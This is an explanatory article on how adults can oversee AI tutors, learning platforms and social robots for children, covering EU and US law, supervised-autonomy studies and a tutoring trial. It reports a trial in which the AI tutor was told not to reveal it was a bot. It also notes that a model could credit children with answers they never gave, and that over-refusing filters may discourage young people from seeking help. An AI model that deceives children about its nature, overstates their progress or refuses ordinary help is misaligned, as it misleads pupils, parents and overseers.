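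The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the stricter training and competence requirements of Article 26 still apply to high-risk systems.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but this rule doesn't require anyone to supervise the system. Bans in force since February 2025 cover harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, including those due to age. One of the bans is especially important for robots in schools.

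### The ban on emotion recognition

The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban to the imbalance of power in these settings, which leaves students particularly vulnerable. Using a banned system would still be unlawful if a teacher approved its conclusions. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

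The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, it doesn't cover inferring them from written text. A platform could therefore guess that a child is frustrated from a typed comment, but not from a webcam.

According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. A classroom robot might therefore lawfully smile back at a child, but logging the child as "happy" and changing the lesson to suit would probably be illegal.

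Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) interprets the ban on emotion recognition broadly. Its *Prohibited practices* page gives a system that monitors students' attention as an example of a banned practice, though many people wouldn't call attention an emotion. Cameras sold to measure classroom "engagement" may therefore also be banned.

The ban also depends on location. It covers "educational institutions", including nurseries and private schools, and extends to online teaching. A family's living room isn't an educational institution, so a robot that infers emotions from a child's face there is not banned, but it is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that lawfully use such systems have had to notify the people exposed to them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

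### Four products under the Act

The table applies these rules to four products. The results are interpretations, since no court has ruled on cases like these.

| Product | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor that picks exercises | Not high-risk under the Commission's draft | Its reports influence grades, it chooses courses or levels, or a court reads "steer" more broadly |
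| A tool that places pupils in sets | High-risk, with no exception because it profiles pupils | It only forms temporary groups within a lesson, which the draft doesn't clearly cover |
| A companion robot sold as a toy | Probably not high-risk | It infers emotions from the child's face or voice, or it meets both conditions for AI in products |
| A therapy robot that reads faces | In a school, banned unless the medical or safety exception applies; elsewhere, high-risk | It stops inferring emotions |

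The tutor's category could change with how teachers use it, even if its code stays the same. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report with grades and recommendations at the end of each unit. Its feedback is formative, but the assistant is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when deciding final grades. A company that sells a practice tool should therefore state clearly whether schools may use its scores for marking.

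For the toy robot, the first condition is that the AI must be a safety component or the regulated product itself. Under the 2026 definition, a safety component is either intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or would endanger people or property if it failed. Software that stops the robot's arm before it traps a finger clearly qualifies. Storytelling software has no safety purpose, and the recitals exclude functions that only provide assistance or convenience. But a storytelling system that malfunctions and encourages a child to do something dangerous might fit the second part of the definition.

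The other condition is that the product requires assessment by an independent third party. Under existing EU toy rules, manufacturers can usually assess their own toys if they fully apply the official standards. The 2026 amendments keep that choice where product law provides it. An AI toy could therefore hold long conversations with a five-year-old every day without being classified as high-risk, although toy-safety and data-protection law would still apply. From August 2030, the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will also require manufacturers to consider children's mental health.

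A social robot built for lessons and not for play might count as machinery rather than a toy. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The therapy robot is likely to be a medical device if its maker presents it as treating a condition or alleviating a disability. Many medical devices need independent assessment, though makers can certify most of the lowest-risk ones themselves. A medical purpose would also strengthen the case for letting the robot read pupils' emotions from their faces at school. If the maker avoids medical rules by selling the robot as "social skills practice", it will struggle to argue that the robot reads emotions for medical reasons.

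Many therapy robots could avoid the problem. For example, in the social-skills exercise where an expert approves each step, the expert also judges the child's answers. A robot can also teach a child to recognise a sad face on a card without inferring how the child feels.

### Decisions made solely by software

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to schools, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already does. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The choice of the next exercise is very unlikely to meet that threshold, but a school placement could. According to the Commission's draft, educational systems listed in Annex III may make such decisions.

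There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's recitals add that such decisions should not concern children, but European data-protection authorities don't treat this as an absolute ban.

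Article 22 of the GDPR binds schools and companies, and it comes closer to the double-check principle than anything in the AI Act. Unless an exception applies, a person must take part in a significant decision before it is final. The authorities require this involvement to be meaningful, which means the person must have the competence and authority to change the outcome. If a school secretary just clicks "accept all" on a list of placements, the decisions still count as fully automated.

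In 2023 the Court of Justice widened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a platform's placement score could fall under Article 22 if teachers nearly always follow it, even if a teacher signs every form. Nobody has settled how far the ruling extends to schools, but it gives them a legal reason to find out how often their teachers disagree with the software.

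Article 22 has limits as a protection for children. It covers single significant decisions better than a long series of small ones, and it depends partly on somebody objecting, which families can't easily do if they don't know that software was involved in a decision.

### Guidance from the Commission, the Council of Europe and UNICEF

The European Commission's 2026 guidelines on AI and data in teaching don't bind schools. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes them as support for teachers, school leaders and education authorities, updating a 2022 edition to cover generative AI and the AI Act. They cover human oversight and include questions for schools to consider. In effect, they encourage informed choice and monitoring, so a school that wants teachers to confirm placements will have to write that rule itself.

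The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has been working towards a legal instrument specifically on AI in education. Its preparatory study, *Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence systems in education* (2024), made the case for one. Such an instrument could be a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, or a recommendation, which only guides governments. Neither would normally give a teacher direct instructions about what to confirm.

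The Council of Europe's general AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, requires the states that join it to take account of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and people with disabilities. It covers oversight and risk management in broad terms and leaves the details to national law.

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children 3.0* (2025) isn't binding either, although it builds on the binding Convention on the Rights of the Child. It sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. These call mainly for regulation, monitoring and information. The guidance is useful for judging whether a product respects children's rights, including their right to be heard, but it has no general rule that an adult must approve consequential decisions.

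### US rules on AI companions and toys

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The main binding federal rule for children's products is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA). It requires companies to tell parents what personal data an online service collects from children under 13 and to get their verifiable consent before collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) updated the rule in 2025, adding biometric identifiers such as voiceprints to the data it covers.

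COPPA also applies to connected toys. In September 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Apitor, which makes programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. The FTC alleged that Apitor's app let a third party in China collect children's location data without parental consent.

The consent COPPA requires differs from the confirmation in the double-check principle. A parent agrees to data collection, often once, before the child starts using the toy, but doesn't approve what the robot later says or how it responds to the child. That same month the FTC also ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, but the orders only gathered information.

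States have gone further on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content, and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human. These are only two examples, and state law in this area is changing quickly.

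Such laws apply to a talking robot only if it meets their definitions. California's law covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A companion robot for children could fit that description, but the three-hour reminders might do little, because a child could use the storytelling robot ELLA briefly every day for months without ever receiving one. Neither state's law requires a parent to watch the conversation or confirm anything the system decides.

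## How can an adult confirm what a social robot does?

A school can hold a placement for days until a teacher confirms it, but a social robot has to answer a child within seconds. People usually answer each other even faster, with a typical gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers, according to research cited in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026).

A parent who had to approve each reply from ELLA, the storytelling robot, would need five seconds to read a 20-word reply at a typical speed of four words a second. Judging the reply and pressing a button would add to that, and the total could come close to the ten-second delays in ELLA's early trials.

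There are four main ways to involve an adult. A hidden operator can choose everything the robot does. The robot can propose actions that an adult may cancel, which is a form of supervised autonomy. An adult can approve the content before the session. The robot can also run by itself while an adult stays near the stop button.

| Arrangement | The adult's work | Delay it adds | Errors the adult can stop |
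|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator (Wizard of Oz) | Constant listening, and choosing every action | Replies took about two to seven seconds in one experiment | Any that the operator notices before pressing a button |
| Supervised autonomy | Constant attention, with fewer choices to make if the proposals are good | Up to a few seconds per action | Wrong actions that the adult spots before the robot carries them out |
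| Content approved in advance | Hours of reading beforehand, little during the session | None | Unsuitable stories or exercises, but not bad timing or misheard answers |
| Full autonomy with a stop button | Little, unless something goes wrong | None | Harm that continues or repeats, but not the first wrong remark |

### A hidden operator

In a Wizard of Oz set-up, a person secretly controls a robot that seems to act by itself. Researchers use this set-up to try out a robot before writing the software to run it. Antony and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on robots for children's learning depended on such operators or on prewritten scripts.

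Miniota and colleagues measured how quickly operators can respond through a robot. Five novices, each with an hour's practice, controlled a robotic head that discussed ethical dilemmas with 25 adults. When the operators saw video and an automatic transcript, the robot took 6.7 seconds on average to reply. When they could also hear the person, the average reply time fell to 2.7 seconds. With a virtual-reality headset that let them speak through the robot in their own voice, it fell to 2.3 seconds.

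The robot also interrupted people less often with the headset, at about 6% of speaker changes compared with 18% when operators relied on transcripts. But the operators rated the headset as the most demanding of the three. Letting operators listen produced the biggest gain in speed, so an adult who checks a robot's replies should probably hear the child and not just read the software's transcript.

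The robot does nothing until its operator chooses an action, so the operator can prevent any error they notice. But they also have to choose every action, and there must be few enough options to do this quickly. In *Cognitive Training for Adults With Developmental Deficits* (Košir, Burnik and colleagues, 2026), a psychologist ran a robot for three adults with intellectual disabilities. The psychologist could label events during the session using the same app that controlled the robot, with up to eight commands, but a robot tutor may need hundreds.

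Secrecy is also a problem with children, because a child who believes the robot is acting alone doesn't know that an adult is listening to everything they tell it.

### Approval in advance, or a stop button

Adults who approve content beforehand do their work before the conversation instead of during it, but there can be a lot to read. ELLA's software wrote 320 stories for ten children over eight days. At about 200 words each, the stories total roughly 64,000 words, which would take nearly four and a half hours to read at four words a second, not counting the questions. The children listened to fewer than half of the stories.

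None of this reading covered the conversation that followed each story. ELLA generates two follow-up questions after the child recalls the story and two more after the child practises the new word. Families had problems mainly in this live conversation, and reading the stories more carefully would not have prevented them. The robot sometimes missed an answer, implied that a correct answer was wrong, or said goodbye when the child had asked for another story. One boy, who had lost a story because of a speech recognition error, said that ELLA "doesn't want to talk to me".

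A stop button lets an adult intervene during a live session. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues, 2025) describes TalBot, a robot that plays a word-guessing game with three preschool children who have language difficulties. During the tests, adults stood ready to step in if a child kept sharing personal information.

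That kind of problem develops over several sentences, so stepping in can work. Stepping in is much less useful against a single hurtful remark, because the child has heard it by the time anyone reaches the button.

### How SPARC works

SPARC, short for "supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies", is a form of supervised autonomy in which the robot learns from the adult who supervises it. The version that researchers tried in schools works like this:

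1. At first the robot proposes nothing. The adult picks its actions on a tablet and marks which items matter, such as the mouse and the wheat in a game about what animals eat.
2. The software stores each action together with the relevant features of the situation.
3. Twice a second, it compares the current situation with the stored ones. If it finds a close enough match, it proposes the action that worked there.
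4. The adult approves the proposal, cancels it or chooses something else. If the adult does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay.
5. The software stores an approval as a good example and a refusal as a bad one, which changes what it proposes next.

If the robot learns from the adult's choices, good proposals should become more common, leaving the adult less to do. Senft, Baxter and colleagues first tested this in *SPARC* in 2015, without any children. One robot played an autistic child sorting pictures of happy and sad faces, and another robot helped it. Ten people from a robotics research group supervised the helper, whose proposals each came with a three-second countdown. Each person supervised both a robot that learned from their choices and one that proposed actions at random.

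Supervisors who started with the learning robot overrode it for 31% of actions, then overrode the random robot for 68%. Those who started with the random robot overrode it for 50% of actions, then overrode the learning robot for 46%, so supervisors clearly overrode the learning robot less in only one of the two orders. The stand-in child did about equally well with either robot, and supervisors tended to find the learning robot less work.

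The results for the random robot are less encouraging. It had only four actions, so a supervisor with one action in mind would have agreed with it about a quarter of the time. Supervisors let through between a third and a half of its actions. Sometimes two actions may have been equally good, but some of the random actions probably went ahead because nobody objected in time.

Senft and colleagues expected that a supervisor using SPARC would press fewer buttons but be just as attentive.

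### The 2019 field study

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues used SPARC in two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Children aged eight to ten played a touchscreen game about food webs, in which animals die unless the child feeds them the right plant or animal. A small humanoid robot sat across the screen from the child and had 655 possible actions, including moving an animal towards its food, reminding the child of the rules and offering encouragement.

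The study compared three groups of 25 children:

- In the passive group, the robot explained the game but didn't help during it.
- In the supervised group, an adult taught and supervised the robot through SPARC.
- In the autonomous group, the robot used what it had learned from the adult, with nobody supervising its actions.

Children in the supervised and autonomous groups discovered more correct feeding pairs than those in the passive group, and the study found no difference between the first two. The supervised group also kept their animals alive longer than the passive group did. There was weaker evidence that the autonomous group did too.

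The robot helped children play the game better but did not measurably help them learn more about food webs. In the knowledge tests, children gained on average 12% of what they still had to learn in the passive group, 11% in the supervised group and 14% in the autonomous group, with no meaningful difference between the groups. Each child played only four rounds of a few minutes at most, which may have been too little for a difference to appear.

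The autonomous result is still impressive, since the robot had learned from little more than three hours with one adult. But Senft and colleagues compared the robot only with one that gave no help, so they accept that prewritten or even random actions might have done as well. Children with special educational needs also played, but their results were left out, so the study provides little evidence about the pupils for whom schools might most want such a robot.

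The adult was a psychology PhD student who supervised all 25 children in her group. The researchers expected her to accept more proposals and start fewer actions herself over time, but the numbers of proposals she accepted and rejected, and of actions she started, stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last.

She nevertheless reported that her workload had fallen. According to her diary, she cancelled almost all of the robot's suggestions in the first three sessions to be safe. From about the twelfth session, she let it carry out more of them. She never fully trusted it, though, and still tended to block suggestions she considered valid. Practice had apparently made the same number of decisions feel easier. She attributed the constant effort to the robot proposing actions too often, sometimes leaving her no time to judge them.

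In a published log of one minute with the 23rd child, the robot proposed eight actions. The supervisor approved two, replaced two with something else and told the robot to wait on the other four, nearly always responding within three seconds. One rejected proposal, to congratulate the child, was right but early, so she had the robot do it a second and a half later.

This level of supervision would be hard to provide in a school, because the supervisor worked with one child at a time and a second researcher was in the room. If a school had that many adults available, they could help the children directly.

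### What happens when silence counts as consent?

The double-check principle requires confirmation, but SPARC's delay only gives the adult a chance to veto. The robot acts unless someone objects in time, so the adult is on the loop by Baum and Laux's test.

The teacher in Senft and colleagues' study vets the robot's actions only while she is watching, though they describe her as vetting every action before the robot carries it out. To create the autonomous group, the researchers replaced her tablet with a program that accepted each proposal after a short delay. A supervised robot whose supervisor has stopped paying attention therefore behaves just like the autonomous one, and the child cannot tell the difference.

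Suppose a robot makes 80 proposals in a session, and eight are wrong. The adult spends a quarter of the session helping another child and misses 20 proposals, two of them wrong. If silence means yes, the robot carries out all 20, including the two mistakes. If silence means no, it carries out none, and the child misses 18 useful hints.

For hints, treating silence as consent may be the better choice, since a badly timed "well done" does little harm. However, it doesn't always save work. In the logged minute from Plymouth, the supervisor replaced two of the eight proposals and stopped four, so she had to act on at least six to get the result she wanted. If silence had meant no, she would have needed to act on only four, the two she approved and the two she replaced. One minute is little evidence, but in any session, treating silence as consent saves effort only if the adult would approve more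 proposals than they would stop without replacing.

A robot could also treat an adult's silence differently depending on the action. It might encourage a child unless the adult objects, but need explicit approval before it ends a therapy exercise early or records that the child has failed a task. Those decisions are rarer and more serious, so the double-check principle suits them better, and the robot could continue with a harmless activity while it waits.

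Designers also have to decide whether the robot should learn from an adult's silence. If the software stores every action the adult doesn't object to as a good example, an adult who looks away for a minute could teach the robot that its mistakes were correct.

### Why therapists keep control

When Senft and colleagues began work on SPARC, Wizard of Oz control was the usual way to run a robot in therapy for autistic children. Their reasons for keeping a therapist involved still seem sound. The best behaviour for the robot is hard to know in advance, and a child may respond differently from one session to the next. A robot that learned by trying random actions could upset the child or set back the therapy.

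They also had reasons to reduce the therapist's control. A therapist busy choosing a robot's next sentence has less attention for the child. In their therapy scenario, the therapist was in the room but interacted with the child only through the robot.

*Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, a review of a neighbouring field, suggests how therapists and robots now share the work. Therapists led ten of the interventions, and only two were fully autonomous or left the arrangement unspecified. Another nine combined therapist control with some robot autonomy. In these, therapists typically set the goals and limits, and the robot ran the exercises and gave feedback.

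Some of those robots ran sessions at home without supervision after a therapist had programmed them. The therapist had approved the plan, but nobody with a therapist's training saw how the child responded to it. This may be acceptable for a familiar arm exercise, but it's riskier for an exercise about emotions, where the child's reaction is much of what the therapist needs to see.

In the strictest arrangement, an expert approves each line before the robot speaks, as with the social-skills robot for autistic children described earlier. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use language models, also describes experimenters approving generated replies before they are spoken. The person approving replies has little time to do so during free conversation.

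### When a language model writes the robot's words

Language models changed what an adult's approval covers. The Plymouth robot had a fixed list of actions, so its supervisor knew roughly what the robot would do when she approved one. If a language model writes a robot's words, an adult who approves "encourage the child" hasn't approved the sentence the child will hear.

Flexibility makes social robots attractive for therapy. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* points to storytelling, explanations that adapt to the child and role-play for practising turn-taking, all of which fixed scripts handle poorly. *A social robot connected with chatGPT to improve cognitive functioning* (Bertacchini, Demarco and colleagues, 2023) describes a humanoid robot linked to ChatGPT for autistic people, but presents only simulated conversations. By 2025, Sundstedt and colleagues had tested TalBot with 13 preschool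 children, and Lee, Kim and colleagues had built a prototype for autistic students, described in *Echo-Teddy* (2025).

Recent robots for children differ in how much they may say unchecked.

| Robot | What adults prepare or approve | What software checks or controls | What the robot may do without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalBot (2025) | The task and instructions for the model | The model steers the talk back to the game | Give clues, judge answers and reply to children |
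| ELLA (2026) | Every story and its three prepared questions | A filter screens live replies for unsafe content | Choose a teaching strategy and word its replies |
| RESET, a calming robot in a primary school | Templates for each activity | Monitoring programs control timing and changes of activity | Start, stop or switch activities, and interrupt a child |

One exchange with TalBot shows why live approval is difficult even for an attentive adult. The robot described a striped animal, and a child answered "tigel". The speech recognition software transcribed this as "dig". The language model inferred from the context that the child probably meant "tiger", and the robot said the answer was almost correct and gave the right word.

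An adult who could see only the transcript might have blocked that reply, even though an adult who had heard the child would have let it through. The same flexibility could also lead the model to credit a child with a word they never said. In a game for children with language difficulties, that could make their progress look better than it is.

ELLA's filter screens for unsafe content and isn't designed to detect harmless replies that don't fit the moment. When one four-year-old ran off to fetch her toy axolotl, ELLA said the girl seemed to be thinking about the story character's "gumption", the word she was meant to learn. The filter could also pass a reply that tells a child a correct answer is wrong, because the words themselves are safe.

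### Software that checks each reply

Some newer systems check a robot's replies for more than safety. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the Grounded Observer, in which one program writes a reply and a second checks it against a set of rules before the robot speaks. The second program also takes the earlier conversation into account, so it can react when a robot has ignored several signs of frustration, even if each reply was acceptable by itself.

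Take a rule that the robot must show empathy when someone is frustrated. The software scores frustration and empathy from 0 to 1. If frustration is above a set level, it rejects a reply when

τ − e > ε,

where e is the reply's empathy score, τ is the minimum and ε is the tolerance. In an example that Ramnauth and colleagues give, the minimum is 0.50 and the tolerance 0.05. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29, so the robot doesn't say it. A reply that scores 0.47 passes, but would fail if the tolerance were 0.01.

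After a rejection, the first program tries again with feedback on what was wrong. The designers can limit the number of attempts and give the robot a safe prewritten response to use if every attempt fails. They can also set a tight tolerance for serious rules and a looser one for style.

RESET uses this approach in a room where an American primary school sends overwhelmed children. The robot ran autonomously there for a month, offering activities such as breathing exercises, drawing and small talk. Since templates supplied most of the content, the monitoring programs mainly controlled when the robot spoke, stayed silent or changed activity. Sometimes the robot deliberately interrupted a child who was stuck on one subject, which a simple politeness rule would have forbidden.

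Even automatic checks take time. Adults who made small talk with a robot sometimes took the short delays caused by rewriting its replies as thoughtful pauses. But Ramnauth and colleagues warn that a late reply can seem dismissive to a distressed child and make things worse, so they treat speed as part of safety.

They also used the framework in a home robot that helps autistic people practise small talk, but its users were adults. One of the robot's most important safeguards was to skip a planned session if it detected several people and an ongoing conversation. The same rule might suit a family home with children, though it could also stop a session when a parent has sat down to join in.

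Ramnauth and colleagues don't promise that such checks will catch every bad reply, because the software can apply a rule only to what it detects. A quiet child may be calm or very upset, and if the software gets the frustration score wrong, it may never apply the empathy rule.

Filters can also cause harm by blocking too much. *CR4T* (2026), a paper on chatbots for adolescents, warns that refusing to discuss sensitive topics may discourage young people from seeking help. A robot that changes the subject whenever a child mentions being hurt could have the same effect.

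With this kind of system, adults can confirm the rules but not each sentence. Some rules are easy to judge, such as "stop prompting a child who keeps refusing to answer". A minimum empathy score of 0.50 is much harder to judge, because a teacher or therapist can't tell from the number which replies it would block. Examples of replies that just pass and just fail would help them decide.

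## How can a teacher or tutor confirm what a learning platform decides?

A learning platform is easier to check than a talking robot because many of its decisions can wait. A child who has just finished some fractions exercises loses little if a teacher looks at the answers before the platform marks the topic as complete. But the teacher needs to know what evidence the decision is based on, and there may be surprisingly little.

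### How does a platform decide that a child has mastered a skill?

Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method behind the earlier fractions example, assumes that a child either has a skill or lacks it. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maths programs MATHia and Lynnette both use it. In the formulas below, P is the software's current estimate of the chance that the child has the skill, and s, g and t are the chances that the child slips, guesses right or learns the skill from one exercise.

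After a correct answer, the software changes the estimate to

P′ = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g].

The top of the fraction is the probability that the child has the skill and answers correctly. The bottom is the probability of a correct answer for any reason, including a lucky guess. After a wrong answer, the formula is

P′ = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)].

In both cases the software then allows for learning:

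new P = P′ + (1 − P′)t.

Suppose P starts at 0.50, with s = 0.10, g = 0.20 and t = 0.10. One correct answer gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82, and allowing for learning raises this to 0.84. A second correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.96, which is above the 0.95 threshold, so practice stops after two questions.

A child who knows nothing about the topic has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of guessing both answers correctly. In a class of 28 such children, about one would pass. If a child who has the skill slips on the first question, the estimate drops to 0.20, and the child then needs three correct answers in a row to get past the threshold.

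A bad starting estimate can cause a larger error than luck. If only 10% of the children in a class have a skill because the class hasn't covered the topic yet, the right estimate for a child after two correct answers would be about 0.78, but a platform that starts everyone at 0.50 reports 0.96. The teacher knows what the class has covered, but the formula doesn't take that into account.

Platforms use different rules, so a teacher who sees "mastered" on two of them can't assume it means the same thing on both. *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes i-Ready, where a pupil passes a lesson by scoring above 64% on a quiz. IXL gives each skill a score from 0 to 100, where above 80 counts as proficient and 100 as mastery.

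### Where can an adult step in?

An adult could confirm a platform's decisions at four points.

| Decision | What the adult confirms | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | The wording of every hint or reply | A tutor has to be online whenever a child is working |
| Each exercise | Which problem the child gets next | There are too many to approve singly, so teachers usually choose a set in advance |
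| Each mastery decision | Whether practice on a skill can stop | A wrong "mastered" looks like success, so nobody complains |
| Each placement | Whether the child changes group or course | Much of the evidence comes from the platform itself |

Mastery decisions are probably the best place for a routine check, because they are far less frequent than messages and the child can start something else while the decision waits. The check could be one new question a few days later. With the numbers above, four out of five lucky guessers would get it wrong, but so would one in ten of the children who have the skill. Questions that require a written answer also help. If they cut the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 5%, the chance of two lucky guesses in a row falls from 4% to 0.25%.

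Teachers can also control the exercises. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths practice website that a school district in Arizona introduced to 6,000 pupils in the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose which problems each pupil got and could upload their own. An AI tutor then helped with the steps through text, drawings and speech, without a teacher confirming what it said.

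Checking exercises that an AI system has written takes more work. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* reports on a 2026 study led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University. Seven maths teachers with 521 pupils between them used ChatGPT to adapt word problems to pupils' interests and repeatedly had to fix the results. For example, a problem about video games in general failed to interest pupils, while one about a particular game worked.

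A fact-checker would have approved the problem about video games in general, but it took someone who knew the class to see that it wouldn't interest the students. Walkington told EdSurge that the effort of adapting ChatGPT's output hadn't decreased over three years, even with training.

### A trial in which tutors approved every message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested the most demanding form of approval. LearnLM is a Google language model trained for teaching, and Eedi is a maths platform that many British schools use in lessons. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

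Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. Pupils got help when they answered the first question of a short unit incorrectly. For 91 pupils, the help was always a prewritten hint. The other 74 got a live chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to have its messages either written by a human tutor or drafted by LearnLM for a tutor to check.

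All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. They could approve, edit or replace each draft, and they had to revise it until they would have been happy to send it as their own. Every message LearnLM wrote, even a minor one, needed a tutor's approval before it reached a pupil.

Pupils couldn't see which kind of chat they were in. The researchers had told them beforehand that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot.

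LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unedited. The table shows how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for how well they did before the trial.

| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
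| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at helping pupils correct their mistake. The last row matters most for learning because pupils answered that question without help. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors there, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the true difference could be large, negligible or slightly negative. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better.

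The comparison uses 704 chats with at most 74 pupils and counts only pupils who went on to the next topic the same day, so it can't show whether they remembered anything a month later. The gap might have been wider if different tutors had worked in each kind of chat. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's way of asking questions, and they may have used it when tutoring alone.

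### What did the tutors change?

The tutors edited or rewrote 926 drafts, and 44.3% of these changes concerned pacing. LearnLM tended to generate more questions after the pupil had found the answer. One draft confirmed that a pupil's answer was correct but then included a question about why. The tutor replaced the question with a short explanation. All five tutors interviewed mentioned this problem, and one described pupils becoming so frustrated that they lost interest.

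Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. Tutors removed emojis that seemed fake, and they liked to greet pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. A further 33.6% made a message clearer or better suited to the question.

Most of this work depended on reading the pupil, and other research suggests that AI tutors are weak at this. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) covers a University of Cambridge experiment in which 149 students aged 16 to 18 worked on maths problems above A-Level standard. Afterwards, 19.2% of those with an AI tutor felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with a human tutor. The lead researcher, Megan Ennion, thinks chatbots are worse than teachers at noticing confusion and frustration. The experiment was a single session at one college, and the human tutors did all the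 tutoring themselves, so it doesn't show whether editing an AI tutor's drafts would reduce stress as much.

The researchers' audit found factual errors in only five of LearnLM's drafts and harmful content in none. Three of the errors misstated details of the exchange. In one, LearnLM replied as if a pupil had chosen "certain" in a probability question when they had chosen "impossible". Another draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it by changing one digit.

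That correction shows why the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The researchers report that tutors approved 76.4% of drafts with "zero or minimal edits", meaning changes of no more than two characters. Nearly all the minimal edits removed or changed an emoji, but correcting the factor also counted as a minimal edit.

The count of five is also probably a minimum, because the search for errors seems to have covered only the drafts that tutors had changed. It would have missed any mistake that a tutor approved. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether the drafts were good or the tutors had stopped checking them closely.

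### Did the supervision itself help?

The trial compared tutors who had LearnLM's help with tutors who didn't, so it measured what LearnLM added to the tutoring. It couldn't measure how much the tutors' checks improved LearnLM's drafts, because no group of pupils received the drafts unchecked.

Without the tutors' edits, those pupils might have done worse than 66.2% on the next topic, if the edits kept frustrated children working. They might have done about as well, since three-quarters of the messages would have been identical. They might also have done better, because many edits let pupils move on sooner, and having to explain a correct answer, however annoying, may help with the next topic.

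SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, from a Stanford group that studies education technology, goes further, taking the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". According to the American broadcaster KRDO, Bibi Groot of Eedi, who co-led the trial, has suggested using AI as a "front line" tutor, with people stepping in when a conversation goes off course or a misconception persists. The trial didn't test this arrangement, which would put tutors on the loop instead of in it, but it may well be sensible.

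Schools and companies have a strong financial reason to drop the tutor, though. After the trial, six tutors ran simulated chats while six others played pupils. With LearnLM drafting, a tutor could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took longer, so the number completed per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. The estimated cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86. Less than half a penny of that paid for the AI and the rest paid for the tutor, so dropping the tutor would save more than 99% of the cost.

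A larger trial won't answer the question either. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week study, again with Google DeepMind, of 1,525 pupils at ten UK schools. The study compares prewritten content, human tutors and two versions of an AI tutor, one of which also receives information about the pupil's past work. A person reviews every AI message in both versions of the AI tutor.

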